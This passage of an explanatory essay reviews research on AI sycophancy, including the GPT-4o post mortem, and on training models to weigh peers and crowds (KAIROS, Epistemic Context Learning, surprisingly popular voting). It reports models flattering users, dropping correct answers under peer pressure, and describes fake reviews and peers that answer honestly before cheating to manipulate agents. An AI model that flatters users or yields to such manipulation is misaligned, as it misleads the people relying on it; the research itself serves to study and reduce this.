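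A developer who picks the variant that voters like best also selects for whatever appeals to voters, and that advantage remains after new votes remove the effect of luck. Willison objected that the operators had ignored another problem, that companies can hide the scores of the variants they reject. Publishing those scores would show how many variants a company had tried before choosing one.

Developers can also train on Arena data. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from similar prompts. Some of that gain may be real skill at what people ask for. The result does not show that the model improved at other work, so a company choosing a model to check contracts should test it on that task.

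### The case for user ratings

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, responded to the company's second account of the update by saying that using thumbs-up data at all is risky. User ratings still have advantages. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also try things that no test designer has thought of. User feedback was part of what OpenAI was monitoring during the weekend when it recognised the GPT-4o problem, which its offline tests had missed.

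Ignoring ratings would also be paternalistic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and a few employees have no special authority over how warmly it should speak to them. Someone whose father has just died may want comfort rather than a balanced assessment of how they handled the funeral. Users' approval is direct evidence of the tone and format they want, and developers should usually follow it on those questions.

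Approval is much weaker evidence that a medical answer is correct or that a user was right to cut off her sister. A developer can still learn from ratings in these cases without using them directly as a reward. If many people give a thumbs-down to answers about one drug, a pharmacist can check whether the dose is wrong or users just didn't like it. The developer can then train on the pharmacist's finding.

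Replacing short-term ratings with long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI proposed, helps only if the new measure reflects whether users benefit. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were also more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot, so counting return visits would probably reward the same behaviour. Asking people a month later whether the advice had helped would be better, although someone who never apologised may not find out what an apology would have achieved.

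OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, because one default can't suit everybody. People who want frank answers would then be able to get them even if most users prefer something else. But this choice can't protect someone who picks a flattering personality and then relies on its answers for an important decision, so the developer still needs a minimum standard of accuracy for every personality.

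### What later models show

OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, included changes to reduce sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues report that the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. They also note that Gemini was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests whether models abandon correct answers when users object. A developer that uses only one sycophancy test before release could therefore approve a model that is badly sycophantic in another way.

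A later experiment suggests that less obvious forms of sycophancy may matter more than praise. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers with help from GPT-5.1. Everyone started with 2-4-6, guessed the rule and then received further examples from the model. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but many people first guess a narrower rule in such tasks, such as "increases by two". If the model then offers 8-10-12, it seems to confirm that guess without testing it.

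With GPT-5.1's default behaviour, 5.9% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sets of even numbers. The default model also raised people's confidence about as much as versions with explicitly sycophantic instructions did. When the researchers told the model to praise people and make them feel clever, 11.8% found the rule, though the difference from the default could be chance. The default model may have been illustrating people's guesses rather than trying to please them, but the effect on their beliefs was the same, and a release test that looked only for compliments would have missed it.

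## Training models to tell reliable crowds from unreliable ones

Training on pooled approval made GPT-4o too agreeable, but training might also teach a model when other people's agreement is worth following. Instructions alone work badly because, as Hussain and Nielbo found, telling a model to stand firm makes it keep more right answers but also reject more good corrections. Other researchers have trained models with peers that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

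### KAIROS

In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) describe KAIROS, a benchmark that works like a quiz contest. Its 3,000 multiple-choice test questions cover reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creative problem-solving. A model first answers each question alone. It then gets the question again, with answers from three to six scripted peers and a record of four earlier rounds. The test varies three things:

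- **The peers' track record.** In the earlier rounds, the peers gave the same answer as the model 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time.
- **The peers' current answers.** Some peers repeat the model's answer. Others give the wrong answer that the model finds most plausible. A third kind gives an implausible wrong answer if the model was right, and the correct answer if it was wrong.
- **The model's own confidence.** The researchers estimate this from how spread out the model's answers are over repeated runs, and divide the questions at the median.

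A peer's track record measures how often it agreed with the model, not how often it was right, so a peer that shared all the model's mistakes would have a perfect record. When peers gave the most plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers if those peers had never agreed with it before, but only 54.0% if they always had. Past agreement is some evidence of accuracy when the model is usually right, but on a subject the model knows badly, it mostly identifies peers with the same gaps.

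Song and colleagues tried several remedies on five small open models, using 10,000 training questions from other sources. In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce the correct answer. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, it writes its own reasoning and gets a reward if the final answer is right. The table shows the five models' average accuracy over all the test questions.

| Training | Alone | With peers | Relative change |
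|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 51.3% | −8% |
| Supervised | 53.3% | 44.2% | −17% |
| Reinforcement learning, with peers in the training questions | 65.6% | 60.7% | −7% |

Prompting had a much smaller effect. With peers, models scored 52.4% when a prompt told them to be confident and independent, and 48.2% when a prompt asked them to reconsider.

The paper's abstract reports that the best reinforcement learning method made models less robust to social influence, but the average relative loss was about the same before and after training. The claim fits some other training set-ups better, especially those without peers. On one set of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-7B trained without peers scored 83.5% alone and 65.3% with peers. After training with peers, it scored 76.6% alone and 74.3% with them. A later version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, concludes that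 carefully configured reinforcement learning improves both accuracy and robustness in smaller models, and that larger models resist social influence better to begin with.

Supervised training seems to have taught models to follow their peers. When peers repeated Qwen2.5-7B's right answers, it kept 81% of them before training and 100% afterwards. When peers gave Llama 3.2 3B the correct answer to a question it had missed, it accepted the correction 44.1% of the time before training and 94.5% afterwards. The peers were right in both cases, but when they gave plausible wrong answers, supervised models could do worse than untrained ones. Reinforcement learning kept resistance to wrong answers within about a point of the untrained level and still helped models correct more mistakes.

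### How training data can teach the wrong rule

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly by itself, and the crowds in its training data are right 90% of the time. If the model has no way to tell which crowds are wrong, training will teach it to always follow the crowd, because that earns the most reward. If the developers then release it into a marketplace full of bought reviews, where the crowd is right 30% of the time, a model that still follows the crowd will also be right 30% of the time.

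| Rule | Crowds right 90% of the time | Crowds right 30% of the time | An even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the crowd | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Always ignore the crowd | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follow only the reliable crowds | 90% | 70% | 80% |

Training data must include unreliable crowds, but that isn't enough. If the model can't distinguish them from reliable ones, an even mix just teaches it to ignore all crowds. A weak clue to reliability doesn't help either. If the model classifies a share *q* of the crowds correctly, its accuracy on the even mix is 50% + 30% × *q*, so it must classify more than two-thirds of them correctly to do better than it would by ignoring them all.

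In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B mathematics problems with answers from two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, and a record of five earlier rounds. Reinforcement learning on the final answers raised the model's accuracy from 67.6% to 73.0%. But when both peers gave wrong answers at test time, the trained model scored only 5.4%. Before training, it had scored 51.4% with no peers.

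During training, one of the two peers always had the right answer, so the model never lost anything by choosing between their answers. It also learned little about which peer to trust. When the previously reliable peer gave the wrong answer and the other gave the right one, accuracy fell only to 62.2%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had 37 questions, but a fall from 27 right answers to two is far too large to be luck.

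A developer who trained a model only on cases where its peers are wrong would reward it for never accepting a correction.

### Epistemic Context Learning

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Epistemic Context Learning (ECL), makes the model judge its peers before it sees their current answers:

1. The model reads the peers' answers to earlier questions and names the most reliable peer. In training, it gets a reward for naming the right one.
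2. The model then gets its own verdict, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the earlier rounds. It gets a separate reward if its final answer is correct.

The record doesn't include the correct answers to the earlier questions, so the model has to judge peers on questions it can answer itself. Combining both rewards in a single step lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model used shortcuts in the current answers instead of analyzing the record. With separate steps and rewards, accuracy rose to 81.1%, or 100% if the peers also showed their reasoning.

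In a harder test, the same model played all four peers. One peer was always right, and the researchers told the other three to introduce errors. The table gives results when models saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU test. The researchers trained the two Qwen models and gave the others only the two-step instructions.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, alone | Peers, no record | ECL | GPQA, alone | Peers, no record | ECL |
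|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 52.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 85.6% | 88.9% | 87.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 91.1% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

These are large gains from a record of only five rounds, in a setting where a simple majority would usually be useless. The tests were small, though, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, so one GPQA answer changes the score by 2.5 points. Qwen3-8B probably did poorly on GPQA because it picked out the reliable peer only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. It presumably had trouble identifying that peer because it couldn't answer many of the earlier questions either.

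The two-step procedure may matter more than the training. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 84.4% with the procedure before any training, slightly higher than after it. However, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 70.0% to 83.3%.

Trusting a peer's record also creates a new weakness. When the reliable peer became unreliable at test time, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.8% to 66.7% on MMLU-Pro, well below the 85.6% it scored alone. Zhou and colleagues reasonably take this drop as proof that the model was using the record. An attacker could exploit that trust by answering honestly for a while and then cheating. GPT-5-mini fell less, from 87.8% to 78.9%, apparently because it checked the trusted peer's answer more carefully.

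One peer was always reliable in this test, so a model never had to reject the whole group. ECL is therefore good evidence that models can learn to find an expert among a few familiar peers, but it doesn't show that they can judge a rating from 12,000 strangers.

### Remembering which peers fail together

Two accurate peers may make the same mistakes, so their individual records do not show whether their agreement adds evidence. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) describes a memory that stores how well each peer does on each kind of task and which peers tend to be right or wrong together. After each decision, the system learns which peers were correct and updates both records.

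On six benchmarks outside its training subjects, a vote weighted by the peers' individual records was right about 60.9% of the time, a modest gain over an ordinary majority vote (59.1%) and the best single peer (57.5%). In another test, the researchers changed which peer was reliable. When 90% of the cases reflected the change, the memory raised accuracy from 71.0% to 77.0% with Qwen3.5-9B making the choice. When the cases were evenly split between the old pattern and the new one, the memory lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 66.0%. Without the record of which peers failed together, accuracy would have fallen to 62.8%.

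This approach requires finding out later who was right. A company running the same three agents on thousands of coding tasks can do that by testing the code. A shopper buying one kettle cannot provide that feedback, but the shop might be able to use its returns data.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method that needs no track record. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

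Suppose 100 people say whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 60 say yes. Those 60 forecast on average that 78% of people will say yes. The other 40 know that it's Canberra but realise that many people get this wrong, so they forecast 66%. The average forecast is

0.60 × 78% + 0.40 × 66% = 73.2%

| Answer | Actual share | Forecast share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 73.2% | −13.2 points |
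| No | 40% | 26.8% | +13.2 points |

"No" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. The method works here because everyone understands how the vote depends on the truth. Suppose they all expect 90% to answer yes if Sydney is the capital, and 60% if it isn't. Nobody is certain which is true, so every forecast lies between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote must therefore be lower than the average forecast if Sydney isn't the capital, and higher if it is.

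That argument holds only if a large crowd of people answer honestly and independently, and share roughly the right idea of how common each opinion would be in each case. The people with the right answer must also know something about the people with the wrong one. If the 40 had thought that hardly anyone would name Sydney, the average forecast could have dropped below 60% and the method would have picked "yes".

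Fake reviews are a serious problem for an agent that applies this method to reviews. Suppose 20 of 100 honest buyers say a charger is safe, and their average forecast for that answer is also 20%. A seller adds ten fake buyers who all call it safe and forecast that nobody else will. "Safe" now has 27% of the answers against an average forecast of 18%, so ten fakes are enough to make it surprisingly popular, though too few to change the majority answer.

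Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, examined the surprisingly popular rule for groups of language models. They used patterns across many questions to calculate what each model's answer implied about the others' answers, rather than asking the models for forecasts. They proved that, in this setting, the correct answer's average lead is no larger under this rule than under majority voting. Their explanation is that the rule corrects errors a whole crowd shares, and capable models have less of this bias than people do.

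That explanation may overrate the models, since copies of one model often make the same mistakes. The main proof assumes that the models' answers are unrelated once the correct answer is fixed, although the results also extend to a more general case. Asking models directly to predict one another's answers would be a different test.

Ai and colleagues also derive the best weights for a vote when each model's accuracy is known. For a choice between two options, the weight is ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The better model should therefore outvote five of the weaker ones but not six. The formula again assumes that the models' errors are unrelated. In their experiments, a modified version of the surprisingly popular rule, which doesn't require knowing each model's accuracy, did better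 than majority voting.

### Same count, different origins

To learn to judge a crowd, a model needs pairs of cases in which the count is the same but the crowd behind it is different. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built cases close to this. Each one has two sources that issue three reports apiece about a yes-or-no fact, and every report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied only how strongly the reports from one source were related, which lets them calculate exactly what a model should believe. If three reports from a single source agree, and the fact was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the answers are:

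| Correlation between the reports | Worth this many independent reports | Chance that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 65% |

Shao and colleagues used these cases to test the common advice to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the advice perfectly, and their probabilities went from almost exactly right to typically off by about 21 percentage points. This happened because they discarded good evidence, as the tool that merged repeated review claims did. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the same advice increased the error when the reports were independent and reduced it when they were copies.

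The prompt specified how closely the reports were related, which a real review page would not do. The study also tested existing models without training them. But exact answers like these could serve as training targets, and Shao and colleagues cite one study that has already trained models towards such targets, using relayed reports whose history the models could see.

A fuller set of training cases would cover the other ways a count can mislead:

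| The same count | Origin that deserves weight | Origin that deserves little | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 downloads | Long-standing accounts | One person's script | Proposal |
| Three matching reports | Three people who looked separately | One person and two who repeated the claim | Tested, and training tried on a related task |
| 56% support among 1,000 people | A random sample | Readers who chose to click | Proposal |

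The model has to learn to judge a crowd by evidence of where it came from rather than by its label. Soffer and colleagues found that models followed a wrong majority 23.5% of the time when it carried a safety credential, up from 13.3% without one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a statement even when nothing in the conversation confirms the claim. If every crowd labeled "verified" in the training data were verified, a model would learn to trust the word. Some training examples should therefore contain false claims of verification, and the true claims should come with proof that the crowd could not have written, such as a shop's own purchase record.

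The training examples should include reliable and unreliable crowds that are each right in some cases and wrong in others. Otherwise a model may learn that fake downloads mean a bad program, when it should usually just judge the program as it would have without the download count. KAIROS already includes both peers who are right and peers who are wrong. Training should also include cases where all the peers are wrong, which Zhou and colleagues used only for testing.

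The final test should include kinds of fakery that never appeared in training. Gemini 3 Flash had opposite results on the two tests of planted web pages, which suggests that success against one kind of fakery is weak evidence of success against another.

### Credit for checking or asking

None of the KAIROS or ECL tests let a model look something up or ask the user a question, even when a quick check would give the answer. Rewarding models for checking is still a proposal, and developers would need to choose the size of the reward carefully.

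Suppose developers give a model one point for a right choice and nothing for a wrong one, and deduct 0.1 points for a check that always finds the truth. Checking then earns 0.9 points, so the model should follow a crowd without checking only if the crowd has more than a 90% chance of being right. If a wrong choice would install malware, the developers might deduct nine points for that choice, which raises the threshold to 99%. Without the small deduction for checking, the model would check everything, and few people want to answer several questions before their agent makes a minor purchase such as toothpaste.

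### Training without an answer key

Everything above rewards a model for being right, and an obvious objection is that judgments about what someone wants can't be checked against known answers. Nobody can look up whether Priya should spend her free evening on a documentary or on football.

The lack of correct answers to train against is less of a problem for groups than it seems. Developers could show a model a petition, ask it to estimate public support, and score the estimate against a survey of a random sample. A group's own rules often determine whether a vote authorised an action. Correct answers are hardest to find when the question is what one person wants, especially when that person's clicks and later opinions disagree. Three substitutes look more promising than thumbs-up ratings, though each has problems.

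A developer could ask people a month after they took the advice whether they were glad they did, but those hurt most may have stopped using the product by then. If 300 of 1,000 users regret taking the advice and leave, and 70 of the remaining 700 also regret it, a survey of current users will show 10% regret when the true figure is 37%.

People could give a considered judgement by deciding again after they have read the relevant facts, heard the other side and had a night to think. This would help distinguish passing impulses from lasting preferences. But it is expensive, and whoever chooses the facts can bias the result. To check for bias, developers could give two groups separate briefings, written by people who disagree, and discard the label if the groups reach very different conclusions.

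Developers can score an agent's choices against the user's stated aim. If a shopper asks for a ceramic kettle under $40, anyone can check whether the agent bought one. The bandwagon test by Tang and colleagues already scores models this way, so training on similar requests would be a small step. But stated aims are often incomplete. Someone who asks for help winning an argument with her sister may care more about staying on good terms with her.

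A clearly stated aim is probably the best place to start, because it is the user's own and is easy to check. Developers can then use regret to learn which kinds of aim tend to turn out badly, and considered judgement is worth the effort for a sample of the decisions that matter most. Where these measures conflict, developers could reward the model for asking the user. Suppose Priya has told her assistant that she wants to stop reading the news in bed, yet she opens every headline it shows her at midnight. A model trained on clicks would send more headlines, while one trained only on her stated aim would block them even if an earthquake had just hit the city her brother was in. A better model would stop offering headlines by default and ask her whether tonight was an exception.
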